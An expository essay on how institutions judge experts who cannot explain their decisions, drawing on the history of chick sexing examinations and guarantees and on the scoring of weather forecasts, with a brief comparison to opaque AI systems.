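# How institutions learned to trust experts who cannot articulate their judgments

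## Judgement that cannot be explained and what can be checked instead

A judgement is tacit when the person who made it cannot state the grounds for it. Doctors, wine judges, weather forecasters and radiologists all rely on tacit judgement to some degree, and the institutions that employ them have had to decide how far to trust it. These institutions mostly check results instead of reasons, by comparing the expert's judgement with what turned out to be true or, when that is unknown, with another judgement of the same case by the same expert or a colleague.

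In 1934, a hatchery owner who wanted to sort chicks by sex might have to trust an expert who could not fully explain how he did it. Egg producers had no use for cockerels, which, according to an early article in *Canadian Poultry Magazine*, crowded the pullets, ate a lot of food and finally sold at a loss, so a hatchery that could separate the sexes on the day of hatching had something valuable to sell. But day-old males and females look almost identical, and most of the people who could tell them apart had trained in Japan. A sexer who offered to sort the owner's chicks for a fee could explain that males have a tiny bump inside the vent, the genital eminence, which most females have lost by hatching. He could not explain how he judged the difficult chicks. Horsey reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that expert sexers say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. One said,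 "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

Poultrymen were understandably suspicious. Beeson (1934), in *Chick Sexing*, a column for Canadian breeders, quoted a letter asking whether the method worked only for a few Japanese with "an extra sense". He replied that there was no mystery to it, and that two weeks of occasional practice had brought his own accuracy to about 80 per cent. In October, Forsyth (1934) reported in *Learning to Sex Chicks* that six of fifteen hatcherymen had finished a four-day class in Ontario with 90 to 95 per cent accuracy. Sceptics in the United States had also checked results. The newspaper report *Easy to Discover Baby Chicks' Sex* describes a trade convention in Grand Rapids where a Japanese expert named Yogo sorted 100 chicks in six and a half minutes. Doubters then opened the chicks and found no mistakes, so they could confirm his accuracy without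 learning how he did it. (Oregon State University dates the expert's American demonstrations to 1933.)

### Why experts fall silent

The standard account of such knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps upright without being able to say how, and may even hold a mistaken theory of balance. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. We attend to a whole, such as a face, while relying on its parts, such as the set of the eyes, without attending to them. We can describe the parts we merely rely on poorly or not at all. British police at the time had witnesses assemble a suspect's likeness from a file of 550 facial characteristics. The result served as only one clue among others, although the same witness might pick out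 the man at once.

On this account, asking experts for reasons can interfere with their skill because it shifts their attention from the whole to the parts, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball. The account also implies that books alone cannot teach such a skill. Polanyi's medical student knows the textbook symptoms but cannot use them until he has practised at the bedside.

Polanyi thought the grounds of a skill could be discovered in part. Motion studies can identify some of a cyclist's muscular acts, but he held that such studies always remain incomplete. Horsey goes further and argues that judgements that feel like recognising a whole actually rest on separate cues. The main evidence Horsey gives is from reading. Practised readers believe they take in words at a glance, yet when psychologists asked "Is it a flower?" and then showed the word "rows", people often said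 yes, which suggests that they had unknowingly converted the letters into sounds. If Horsey is right, a sexer's judgement has definite grounds that a patient outsider could work out and teach, even though the sexer cannot report them. That would help people train more sexers, but it would do little to help an owner who must decide this week whether to hire one.

Some experts cannot explain their judgments because they have no access to the process that produces them. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 breast specialists 200 mammograms for half a second each and asked them to rate each one from 0 (confidently normal) to 100 (confidently abnormal). The researchers scored the ratings on a scale where 0.5 means guesswork and 1 means perfect separation of abnormal from normal. For images containing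 a cancer, the median score was 0.81. The set also included older mammograms of women who developed cancer later. These showed no sign of disease even in hindsight, so a specialist asked to justify a rating would have had nothing on the image to point to. The median score for these images was about 0.56, only slightly better than guessing, but 20 of the 23 specialists scored above 0.5.

It is less settled whether these experts can know that something is wrong without knowing where. In earlier experiments by Evans and colleagues, radiologists detected abnormalities after half a second but did no better than chance at marking their location. Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, repeated the task, analysed the errors more closely, and found that many of the apparently wrong clicks carried rough information about location. Radiologists who seem not to know where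 an abnormality is may therefore sometimes have a rough idea.

Other experts can inspect their experience but lack words for it, most obviously with smell. Croijmans and Majid (2016) note in *Not All Flavor Expertise Is Equal* that most people can correctly name only about half of everyday odours, such as cinnamon or peanut butter. English speakers mostly describe smells by naming a source ("it smells like a banana") or using metaphor. Even wine writers, who write such descriptions for a living, have acknowledged the difficulty. Pressing experts for words may also do harm, because describing a face or a taste can make a person worse at recognising it afterwards. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing, and according to *Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise*, it is most likely when someone's perceptual skill exceeds their verbal skill.

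Other experts can explain their judgments at length, but only another expert could assess their reasons. The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls the statements in such an explanation "esoteric", meaning that a layperson can't tell whether they are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) allows that a layperson watching two specialists argue may learn something if one rebuts every point and the other never does. But a well-coached witness can appear just as convincing.

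The sociologist Harry Collins adds more mundane causes. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) lists five kinds of untold knowledge, including deliberate concealment of the tricks of the trade and knowledge that goes unsaid because the expert does not realise the listener needs it. His example is a measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings when struck. For about 20 years, a Moscow group had reported extremely long ringing that no Western laboratory could reproduce. In 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow and did not see a single successful measurement, but the care with which the Russians worked convinced them that the result was real. They went on believing it through months of failed attempts, until they reproduced it in June 1999 with a Russian colleague present.

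The Glasgow physicists could recognise care in an experiment because they did experiments themselves. A hatchery owner watching a sexer work has no such experience, and an honest sexer, a secretive one and a fraud may all give the owner much the same answer to "How do you know?"

### What a layperson can measure

Goldman gets round this by observing that a statement can be beyond a layperson at one time and easy to check at another. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly makes such statements before laypeople can check them, and repeatedly turns out to be right, must have some way of knowing, and a layperson can conclude this without finding out what it is. The evidence is the person's track record, meaning their past judgements compared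 with what turned out to be true.

A track record needs a *known answer*, the true state of a case, established independently of the judge. At Grand Rapids, the answer came from opening the chicks. Suppose a beginner sorts 100 chicks by calling every one with a visible eminence male, and the hatchery then opens them and finds 50 males and 50 females. According to Beeson, about 40 per cent of females still have an eminence at hatching, so assume that all 50 males and 20 of the females show one. The beginner has then called 70 chicks male and 30 female.

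*Accuracy* is the share of calls that match the known answer. Here it is 80 per cent, since 50 males and 30 females went into the right box. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the judge correctly identifies, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that the judge correctly identifies. If males are the cases, the beginner has a sensitivity of 100 per cent (50 out of 50) and a specificity of 60 per cent (30 out of 50). The accuracy figure alone does not show that all 20 errors were females, the chicks the owner wants to keep.

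Accuracy misleads even more when cases are rare. If ten of 1,000 women at a screening clinic have cancer, a reader who clears everybody is 99 per cent accurate but has a sensitivity of zero. A reader who catches eight of the ten and wrongly recalls 50 healthy women has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of about 95 per cent, but an accuracy of only 94.8 per cent. Readers can also raise their sensitivity and lower their specificity simply by recalling women more readily, so neither figure means much without the other.

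Some experts state their judgements as probabilities. A forecaster who says "70 per cent chance of rain" has not made a mistake if the day stays dry, and a single forecast shows almost nothing about the forecaster's accuracy. Over many forecasts, one can measure *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If the forecaster gives 70 per cent on 20 days and it rains on 14 of them, the calibration is perfect. If it rains on only ten, the forecasts were too high.

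The remaining two measures don't require knowing the correct answer. *Consistency* is how closely one judge's repeated judgements of the same case match. If a wine judge unknowingly tastes 20 wines twice and gives 15 of them the same medal both times, the judge is 75 per cent consistent. *Agreement* is how closely different judges' judgements of the same case match. If two judges taste those 20 wines and give the same medal to 12, their agreement is 60 per cent.

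Low consistency limits how accurate a judge can be. If each wine deserves one particular medal, then a judge who gave five wines two different medals was wrong at least five times in 40 verdicts, and so was at most 87.5 per cent accurate. We can work this out without knowing the right medals. High consistency, however, does not show that a judge is accurate. If the beginner applies the same rule to the same 100 chicks in a different order, all 100 calls repeat, and the same 20 females go into the wrong box. Consistency is perfect, but accuracy is still 80 per cent. If the beginner then teaches the rule to two friends, all three will agree about every chick and be wrong about the same 20.

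Goldman's version of the three friends is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so their agreement adds nothing to the guru's credibility. Further opinions carry weight to the extent that the people who hold them are reliable and formed them at least partly independently, and a layperson often cannot tell whether they did.

### Four checks

Institutions have built four kinds of check on these measures.

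| Check | What goes in | What the checker compares | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with a known answer | Cases whose true state the tester knows or can find out | The judge's calls with the true states | A known answer |
| Scored forecast | Probabilities stated before the event | The probabilities with what then happens | An outcome that arrives later |
| Blind retest | The same case twice, without the judge knowing | The judge's first verdict with the second | A repeatable case |
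| Second reading | One case, given to two judges | One judge's verdict with the other's | A second judge |

The last column matters in practice. Obtaining a known answer can be destructive, and at Grand Rapids it meant killing the chicks. Waiting for an outcome is less destructive, but the outcome may arrive late and incomplete. *Chicken Sexing* (1936), a letter printed in The Press in New Zealand, describes such a case. Its writer, a poultry keeper who signed himself "H.", had paid to have 170 chicks sexed. The sexer declared 62 of them roosters, which were killed, and five more chicks died. A month later, at least 30 of the 103 supposed pullets were growing into roosters. H. had expected 95 per cent accuracy and asked whether he was "just unlucky".

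His figures put an upper limit on the sexer's sensitivity. If all 62 dead chicks were male, the sexer caught 62 of 92 roosters, or 67 per cent. Specificity cannot be calculated, because nobody recorded how many of the 62 were female, and they were killed on the sexer's verdict before anyone could wait to find out.

The owner of one of today's widely used AI systems is in much the same position as the hatchery owner. Developers train such a system with an automatic procedure that adjusts a vast set of numbers until the outputs score well. Because they do not write its rules by hand, they cannot find the reasons for a particular answer by reading the code.

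## Chick sexing: tests with a known answer

Anyone who doubts a sexer's verdict on a chick can dissect the bird or wait about a month for its comb to grow. Sexers are therefore unusually easy to test, and between the 1920s and the 1960s the poultry trade developed competitions, examinations and money-back guarantees for doing so. Enough figures survive to estimate how much protection these gave a hatchery.

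### From Chiba to Grand Rapids

Nishio (2019), a Japanese rice researcher who collects stories of farm inventions, traces the method to 1924, when Kiyoshi Masui, Shigeo Hashimoto and Isamu Ono worked it out at an experiment station in Chiba. Artificial incubation had greatly increased the number of chicks, and farmers in a depression could not afford to feed males for the month it took to recognise them. One farmer, Manabu Kojima, came to the station to learn the technique and brought his daughter because his own hands were too stiff to pick up chicks. At home he found that many females had doubtful bumps too. He examined 20,000 chicks and wrote a guide to the forms and colours of the bumps, which encouraged Masui to refine the method. The first sexers' association was formed in 1929, and sexers began to compete. Early contestants took 13 minutes to sort 100 chicks and made mistakes, while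 Yogo, the expert at Grand Rapids, sorted them without error in half that time.

The Japanese therefore had a written guide to the skill before most Western poultrymen had heard of it. Even so, Norman Whitehead and Quinton Moffett, two young Canadians who had taught themselves to sex chicks with 80 to 90 per cent accuracy, complained in a letter to Beeson that many people took the new profession for "some kind of Japanese mysticism or magic". Beeson blamed an inherited Western picture of "the Oriental" as a mystic. The method may also have encouraged the suspicion. Beeson warned that nobody could learn it from the textbook, *Sexing Baby Chicks*, without a supply of live birds, because a beginner who cannot yet open the vent properly sees nothing there.

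The disbelief persisted after the Second World War. In Densho's *Arnold T. Maeda Interview* (2012), Maeda, a Japanese American who learned the trade in Pennsylvania after the war, describes his first assignment, in South Dakota. A man who had been watching through a window called him over, asked what he was doing, and told him that nobody could sex chicks that fast. Maeda told the man to have it his way and said he was doing his job.

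At first, hatcheries had to take someone else's word that a chick sexer was accurate. *Chick Sexing News* (1934), in Canadian Poultry Magazine, reported that no Canadian was yet fast and accurate enough to work professionally, and that the Chick Sexing Association of America was therefore bringing in young Japanese experts who could sort 5,000 chicks a day with 97 to 100 per cent accuracy. The association promised never to employ an unqualified sexer, a promise the magazine presented as protection for the poultryman. But owners who couldn't judge a sexer's skill had little way to judge the association's standards.

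Demand soon exceeded the supply of good sexers. In New Zealand, the 1936 newspaper article *Day-Old Pullets* blamed complaints about cockerels among the pullets on "ignorance or inefficiency" in the sexer or the employer, and noted that only one qualified sexer had worked in the North Island the season before. Later that year the country's Department of Agriculture offered to hold examinations in three cities if at least four candidates came forward in each, according to a newspaper report on a Dunedin resident's experiments. Britain's National Poultry Council had held an examination by May 1938, the agriculture minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1938). In 1962, Western Australia's Department of Agriculture was still inviting candidates to an evening test in South Perth, with a special certificate for those who passed (*Chick sexing examination*).

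The first American schools for sexers opened in 1934, according to *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987). Doubters had opened Yogo's chicks at the convention of the International Baby Chick Association, and in 1937 the association approved the Japanese method. Owners still had to judge which people were good at it, and some seem to have used ancestry as a guide. The historian Eiichiro Azuma argues that Japanese American sexers marketed themselves partly through stereotypes such as small hands, according to Van Harmelen in the *Densho Encyclopedia*. Beeson had large hands and managed after a few awkward days. By 1942 Japanese Americans dominated the trade. When the government forced them from the West Coast that year, agricultural experts warned California that it could not train replacements in time for the spring season.

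### What a mistake cost

Maeda's school graded its students and assigned them to hatcheries by grade. Those who fell short could not work, he said, "because there's a guarantee". A sexer whose accuracy dropped below the guaranteed level had to compensate the hatchery, and could owe more than the job had paid. Bad work also damaged the school's reputation, so the school had a reason not to send out weak sexers. Early in his career, Maeda went back to take further tests.

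A good sexer earned a penny a chick and sorted about 800 an hour, which came to at least $8 an hour. Roy Akune, who trained as a sexer in Chicago in 1953, remembered that a carpenter might make $2.50 an hour at the time. He told Yokota, in *Japanese American Chick Sexers in Chicago*, that a good sexer guaranteed better than 98 per cent accuracy and paid a penalty if accuracy fell below 97.

One hatchery in the 1960s had a simpler rule, which Biederman and Shiffrar learned about from sexers they interviewed. It paid 1 cent for each chick the sexer got right and charged 35 cents for each one the sexer got wrong. If *p* is the share of chicks a sexer gets right, the average earnings per chick, in cents, are

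*p* − 35(1 − *p*) = 36*p* − 35.

A sexer breaks even when *p* is 35/36, or about 97.2 per cent. Over 1,000 chicks, a sexer with 99 per cent accuracy earns $9.90 for the 990 correct calls and loses $3.50 for the ten errors, for a net gain of $6.40. A sexer with 95 per cent accuracy earns $9.50 and loses $17.50, for a net loss of $8.

The rule also discourages haste. Under a plain piece rate, a sexer who speeds up from 800 to 1,000 chicks an hour earns a quarter more. Under this rule, if accuracy slips from 99 to 98 per cent, hourly earnings fall from $5.12 to $2.80. Because sexers pay for their own errors, those who know they are not good enough have a reason to leave before the hatchery finds out. Many people did leave the trade. Jimmy Doi, who attended the Chicago school in the early 1950s, recalled that of the dozen or so who started, only about three kept sexing. Long winter drives between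 hatcheries may explain much of that, so the departures can't be attributed to the penalties alone.

### How many chicks make a test

A hatchery would prefer to know before the season which sexers are 95 per cent accurate. An examination can identify them, but only if it includes enough chicks.

Suppose a sexer has the same chance *p* of being right about each chick, and the results are independent. Across tests of *n* chicks, the number of correct calls then has a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). For a student who is right 80 per cent of the time and sorts 25 chicks, this is two chicks, or eight percentage points.

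In March 1934 the Canadian Poultry Magazine printed the scores of three students who had just finished a two-week course. Each had taken three tests of 25 chicks. James Forshaw scored 92, 72 and 80 per cent. Chance could explain that spread, since someone with a steady accuracy of 80 per cent would score 92 or more on about one test in ten, and 72 or less on more than one in five. Mrs Dunford scored 80, 76 and 84. R. V. Wilcox scored 80, 88 and 80, and the magazine called him "the steadiest of the lot", although Dunford's scores varied slightly less. The nine scores are no more spread out than we would expect from three equally skilled people. They show that the students had learned something, since guessing would have given about 50 per cent, but they give no reason to prefer one student to another.

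Yogo's perfect score on 100 chicks at Grand Rapids is stronger evidence. It rules out guessing beyond reasonable doubt, which settled whether chick sexing was real. But it could not establish whether an expert was good enough to meet a 98 per cent guarantee, because a sexer with a true accuracy of 97 per cent would sort 100 chicks without error about once in 21 attempts. Under the 1960s pay rule, that sexer would lose money.

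If a school had used Akune's 98 per cent as its pass mark, a sexer could have made at most two errors in a test of 100 chicks, or ten in a test of 500. The table shows how often sexers of different ability would pass each test. The last column gives their earnings under the 1960s pay rule.

| True accuracy | Chance of passing, 100 chicks | Chance of passing, 500 chicks | Earnings per 1,000 chicks |
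|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 12% | less than 0.1% | −$8.00 |
| 97% | 42% | 11% | −$0.80 |
| 98% | 68% | 58% | $2.80 |
| 99% | 92% | 99% | $6.40 |

On the shorter test, one in twelve of the 99 per cent sexers would fail and about one in eight of the 95 per cent sexers would pass. Allowing repeat attempts makes the test weaker. If a 95 per cent sexer has five attempts and needs only one pass, the chance of getting a certificate rises to 47 per cent. If the school instead requires two passes in a row, that chance falls to about 1.4 per cent, while a 99 per cent sexer still succeeds 85 per cent of the time. Retests like Maeda's could therefore screen out many more of the weaker sexers, provided that a failure counted.

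These figures assume that errors are independent, which is probably too generous. Beeson wondered whether breeds might inherit particular shapes of eminence. If they do, chicks from one flock may be unusually easy or hard to sex, and scores will vary more than the formula predicts. But the professional sexers Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed said they never tried to even out a tray by calling the last difficult chicks female because they had already found many males. This would help keep one call from affecting the next.

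An experienced sexer could sort 500 chicks in about half an hour. The birds were a greater expense than the time, because an examiner who wanted to know their sex immediately had to cut them open. Students at the Chicago school paid around $300 for tuition and the chicks used in their final examinations.

A guarantee avoids this expense by using ordinary work as the test. If a sexer sorts 5,000 chicks in a day and the hatchery can find out the true sex of every bird, it can estimate that day's accuracy to within about half a percentage point. Usually it can't find this out, because cockerels among the pullets show up within weeks, as with H.'s flock in New Zealand, but any pullets among the cockerels may already be dead.

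Biederman and Shiffrar report that sexers could deal with a doubtful chick by calling it male, which hid the possible mistake. If a batch of 1,000 contains 20 doubtful chicks, ten of each sex, a sexer who guesses will put about five cockerels among the pullets and five pullets among the cockerels. A sexer who calls all 20 male also makes ten errors, but all of them are pullets in the cockerel box. If the hatchery charges only for errors that buyers discover, the sexer avoids about $1.75 in penalties, and the hatchery loses five more of the birds it wanted to keep. An examination in which someone cuts open every chick would expose the habit, especially if the examiner scores the sexes separately. Maeda's trophy recorded 100 per cent on the pullets and, as he remembered it, 98 or 99 on the cockerels.

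When sexers cared more about the answer than the penalty, they passed an ambiguous chick to colleagues, and if they disagreed, someone cut it open on the spot to check its sex organs.

### What the sexers had learned

Sexers' descriptions of the skill don't explain their accuracy. Maeda said that basically "the cockerels have an eminence and the pullets don't". Taken literally, that is the beginner's rule, which misclassifies many females as male. Akune said that the female organs shone like the moon and the male ones were dull, but none of the professionals in Biederman and Shiffrar's study reported using colour regularly. They talked about learning "types". One counted 45 for each sex, and another had heard that there were more than 1,000.

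Biederman had puzzled over the problem on and off for almost two decades. A psychology textbook reproduced 18 photographs of chicks' vents that T. H. Canfield had published in 1941, and neither Biederman nor most of the colleagues he asked could find what separated the males from the females. In 1984 he read a newspaper article about Heimer Carlson, a semi-retired Californian who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. He and Shiffrar watched Carlson work and asked him to circle the critical area on each photograph. Carlson circled the eminence, which is about the size of a pinhead and is known to sexers as the bead. Once the researchers knew where to look, they noticed that the bead bulged in males and was flat or hollow in females. They sketched the difference, and Carlson agreed that it was the right one.

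They then tested how much this rule would help novices. Thirty-six students and staff at two universities, none with any known experience of chick sexing, judged the 18 photographs. They knew that half showed males, but received no feedback on their answers. Those at one university then spent about a minute reading instructions to find the two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between or just above their ends. A round, full swelling there meant a male, and a pointed or flat one meant a female. Everyone then judged the same photographs again in a different order.

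Average accuracy rose from 60.5 per cent before the instructions to 84 per cent after. Without instructions, accuracy fell from 59.0 to 54.1 per cent, so a second look did not help by itself. Five professional sexers with 18 to 36 years of full-time experience averaged 72 per cent on the same photographs.

The novices had also begun to make the same mistakes as the professionals. For each photograph, the researchers calculated what share of each group had judged it correctly, and then correlated the groups' results. A correlation of 1 would mean that the results rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean no such relation. The correlation between novices and professionals was 0.21 before the instructions and 0.82 after them. This suggests that the professionals were relying largely on the shape of the bead, whatever they said about types. However, the researchers tested their rule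 on the same 18 photographs in which they had found it, so it may fit other chicks less well.

The skill could therefore be partly explained, and an outsider had found part of the explanation by asking an expert where he looked. None of the professionals could remember seeing such a diagram in training. They had learned by sorting live birds and having experts check the results. Beeson's readers already had a textbook with photographs of the different types in 1934, although Biederman and Shiffrar believed that only Canfield's photographs showed the variations. The trade seems to have had ways to teach the skill more explicitly and to have abandoned them.

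Horsey argues that a pointer of this kind helps so much because people can learn to use visual cues without being aware of it, but only if they are already paying attention to the right place. Our attention goes naturally to faces and animals, so we learn to recognise them from casual exposure. It doesn't go naturally to a pinhead-sized bump in a chick's vent, which would explain why people kept poultry for millennia without learning to sex the chicks. Once a teacher has directed the student's attention there, the student learns the cues through thousands of repetitions.

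Horsey compares this with the training of British aircraft spotters in 1940. Enthusiasts could identify planes very well but did not know how they had learned to, so the training centres had to develop their courses partly by trial and error.

The photograph experiment supports what this account says about attention. It can't show how a rule becomes fast and unconscious, because the novices had only just read theirs and could presumably have repeated it. Biederman and Shiffrar doubted that the novices could match professionals in a hatchery, where the work also requires manual skill. The professionals estimated that they had needed about 2.4 months to reach 95 per cent accuracy and more than three years to reach their best. They spent much of the later training on rare types.

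### Why experts failed on photographs

The professionals' 72 per cent on the photographs is surprisingly low, since they estimated their best accuracy at work at about 99.4 per cent. Their estimate is plausible because hatcheries kept careful records in order to pay them. Two differences between the photographs and the job seem to explain most of the gap.

Canfield had chosen his photographs to show rare and difficult types. All five professionals correctly judged the most common types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the results by how often each type had appeared in a sample of 10,000 chicks, the professionals' expected accuracy rose to 84.1 per cent and the instructed novices' to 89.8 per cent. The researchers guessed that the rest of the gap came from using photographs. A sexer with a live chick can press and release the vent and watch the bead change shape, but a photograph shows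 only one view. In one picture of a female, the camera angle made a hollow bead look rounded, and all five professionals called it male.

A hatchery owner who had tested these people only on the photographs would have turned away five excellent sexers and might have hired students with a minute's training. A certificate earned on ordinary live chicks can also mislead, because it is weak evidence of skill with rare ones. The rarest male type in Canfield's sample made up 0.58 per cent of males. An examination with 50 males would include none of these about three times in four, so a candidate could pass without ever having seen one. Akune found that some breeds were harder to sex than others, and said that sexers made more mistakes with chicks more than 12 hours old. An examiner who uses fresh chicks of a single breed therefore learns little about how a candidate will do with older chicks of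 mixed breeds.

### What is replacing the sexers

Many hatcheries no longer need expert sexers because they use chicks bred for feather sexing. Breeders cross strains so that female chicks grow their wing feathers faster than males, and a worker compares the feathers. Rikimaru, Tazawa and colleagues (2023) found this as accurate as vent sexing in Hinai-jidori chicks, a Japanese regional breed. They had looked for an alternative because sexers were becoming fewer and older, and producers feared more mistakes. Feather sexing is easier but still takes training, and they warn that accuracy drops sharply when people do it incorrectly. Even an easy method does not always replace experts at once. Maeda remembered hatcherymen who insisted on paying sexers even for breeds with a shoulder marking that anyone could have used.

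Vent sexing survived longer where feather sexing did not suit the birds, as in companies that breed meat chickens. According to the UK government's *Chick Sexer (Vent Sexer)* (2005), a guidance note on work permits, the industry required 98 per cent accuracy and at least 700 chicks an hour after three years' training. No British college taught the skill, and sexers did not have to register with any professional body. By 2010, Japan's workforce had fallen from more than 1,000 sexers to a few hundred, according to Poultry World's *Specialist vent sexing on the decline in Japan*. Three students finished the Nagoya school's course that year, while one sexer recalled about 30 students when he attended in 1967.

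A newer approach is to determine the sex before the chick hatches, which also spares hatcheries from killing newly hatched males. Animal Rights Center Japan's *Banning male chick culling around the world*, a campaign group's survey, dates its introduction to 2023 in Norway, 2024 in the United States and May 2026 in Australia. The group could not confirm any commercial use in Japan. According to the group's *Japanese in-ovo sexing technology for practical use*, the agriculture ministry told a parliamentary committee in 2024 that a Japanese state research organisation was developing a method that uses AI to analyse images of the inside of the egg in the first seven days of incubation.

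Others have tried to automate the sexer's own judgement. Kumamoto Prefecture's Agricultural Research Centre (2021) photographed the vents of chicks that a professional had sorted and used the pictures to train image-recognition software. Its accuracy was 90.1 per cent for one local breed and 92.5 per cent for another, but only 84.7 per cent when a single program handled both. The 1960s hatchery would have charged a sexer with 92.5 per cent accuracy $17 for every 1,000 chicks. The test used the professional's verdicts as the known answers, so if the professional had misjudged a chick, a correct answer from the software would have counted as an error.

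## Weather forecasting: scoring probabilities against outcomes

A hatchery had to kill a chick or wait a month to check a sexer's verdict. A weather forecaster can usually check a forecast within a day, for free, but scoring many forecasts fairly against their outcomes is harder than it looks. Meteorologists began arguing about how to do it in 1884, because of John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps.

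That March, Finley started forecasting tornadoes for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Twice a day he studied the weather map and declared the conditions in each district favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. In July he published three months of results, and more than 95 per cent of the forecasts had been right. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the figures into a table with four cells:

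| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6 per cent: 28 times when he forecast a tornado and 2,680 times when he forecast none. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who said "no tornado" every time, without looking at a map, would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2 per cent. Finley had made the same mistake as a clinic that praises a reader for clearing every woman when hardly any have cancer.

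Gilbert wanted a score that gave no credit for easy cases. He left out the 2,680 periods in which Finley had predicted no tornado and none had occurred, and divided Finley's 28 hits by the remaining 123 periods, which gives 0.23. He then allowed for luck. Someone who issued 100 warnings at random over the 2,803 periods would, on average, hit about 1.8 of the 51 tornadoes (100 × 51/2,803). Subtracting 1.8 from the numerator and denominator lowers the score to 0.22.

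In November the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed something different. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some of the predictions and a random guesser the rest, and asked what share the infallible one would need to have made to produce Finley's table. The answer is the share of tornadoes that Finley caught minus the share of quiet periods in which he raised a false alarm:

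28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523.

This equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A month later the mathematician M. H. Doolittle took the share of warnings that came true and the share of tornadoes that Finley had warned of, applied Gilbert's allowance for luck to each, and multiplied the results to get 0.14.

So the same 2,803 forecasts scored 0.97, 0.52, 0.22 or 0.14, depending on whose method was used. Finley does better on Peirce's score than on Gilbert's because Peirce's divides his 72 false alarms by the 2,752 periods without tornadoes, which makes them count for little, while Gilbert's weighs them against his 28 hits. Both methods are reasonable, but they suit people with different concerns. Peirce recognized this and gave a formula for the average profit from a forecast. On Finley's figures, a town that prepared after every warning would profit if preparing for a real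 tornado saved it more than 72/28, or about 2.6, times the cost of a false alarm. A forecaster who always said "no" would have high accuracy but would score zero with Gilbert and Peirce and never save the town anything.

The critics also disagreed about what counted as a hit. Finley gave himself no credit for a tornado just over the district border, and admitted that reports from his 800-odd stations were incomplete, so some of his apparent false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported. H. A. Hazen's *Verification of Tornado Predictions* (1887) gave partial credit for near misses and scored Finley's forecasts for June 1885 at 49 per cent. His contemporary Curtis applied Gilbert's luck-adjusted score to the same month, district by district, and got 0.14.

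### From yes or no to a number

CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research body, notes that Finley predicted tornadoes about twice as often as they occurred. This was partly because he had to choose between two words, "favourable" and "unfavourable". A tornado followed 28 per cent of his "favourable" forecasts and 0.85 per cent of his "unfavourable" ones. He had found conditions in which a tornado was about 33 times as likely, but he could report them only by issuing warnings that were mostly wrong.

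A forecaster who states probabilities avoids this but needs a different kind of score. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published the usual one in 1950. If *f* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the *Brier score* is the average of (*f* − *o*)² over all the forecasts. A perfect score is zero. A single forecast of an 80 per cent chance of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry.

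The score mixes several things together. In the 1950s the meteorologist Frederick Sanders separated the part due to poor calibration from the rest, and in 1973 Allan Murphy, who would later write the history of the Finley affair, published the three-part version that forecasters use now. Group the forecasts by stated probability. Group *k* contains *n*ₖ forecasts of *f*ₖ, and the event follows a share *o*ₖ of them. Write *N* for the total number of forecasts and *ō* for how often the event happens overall. Then

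Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*).

Meteorologists call the first term *reliability*. It measures calibration and is zero when every stated probability matches how often the event happened. The term after the minus sign, *resolution*, measures how far the forecaster separates occasions when the event is likely from occasions when it is not. Higher resolution lowers the score, and a lower score is better. The last term, *uncertainty*, depends only on the weather.

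Suppose a forecaster says 20 per cent on 50 days, ten of which turn out rainy, and 80 per cent on another 50, of which 40 turn out rainy. Both numbers match the outcomes, so the reliability term is 0. It rained on half the days overall, and each group is 0.3 away from that, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The score is

0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16.

A colleague who says 50 per cent every day is also perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half the days, but has no resolution and scores 0.25. Anyone who knows the local climate can achieve this calibration, and there are proofs that a forecaster can do so without knowing anything about the weather. A third forecaster sorts the days exactly as the first did, but says 0 and 100 per cent instead of 20 and 80. Resolution is still 0.09, but each forecast is now 0.2 away from the observed frequency, so the reliability term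 is 0.04 and the score rises to 0.20.

Users can correct only one of these two faults. Someone with the third forecaster's record can read "100 per cent" as 80 and "0" as 20, and so get the same information the first forecaster gave. Nobody can do this for the forecaster who always says 50, because those forecasts don't distinguish one day from another.

Raw scores from different climates aren't comparable, because uncertainty depends on the place. In a desert town where it rains on 4 per cent of days, someone who says "4 per cent" every morning scores about 0.04, much better than the skilled forecaster's 0.16. Meteorologists therefore usually report a *skill score*, the percentage by which the forecaster improves on someone who always states the local average. The forecaster who says 20 and 80 has a skill score of 1 − 0.16/0.25, or 36 per cent.

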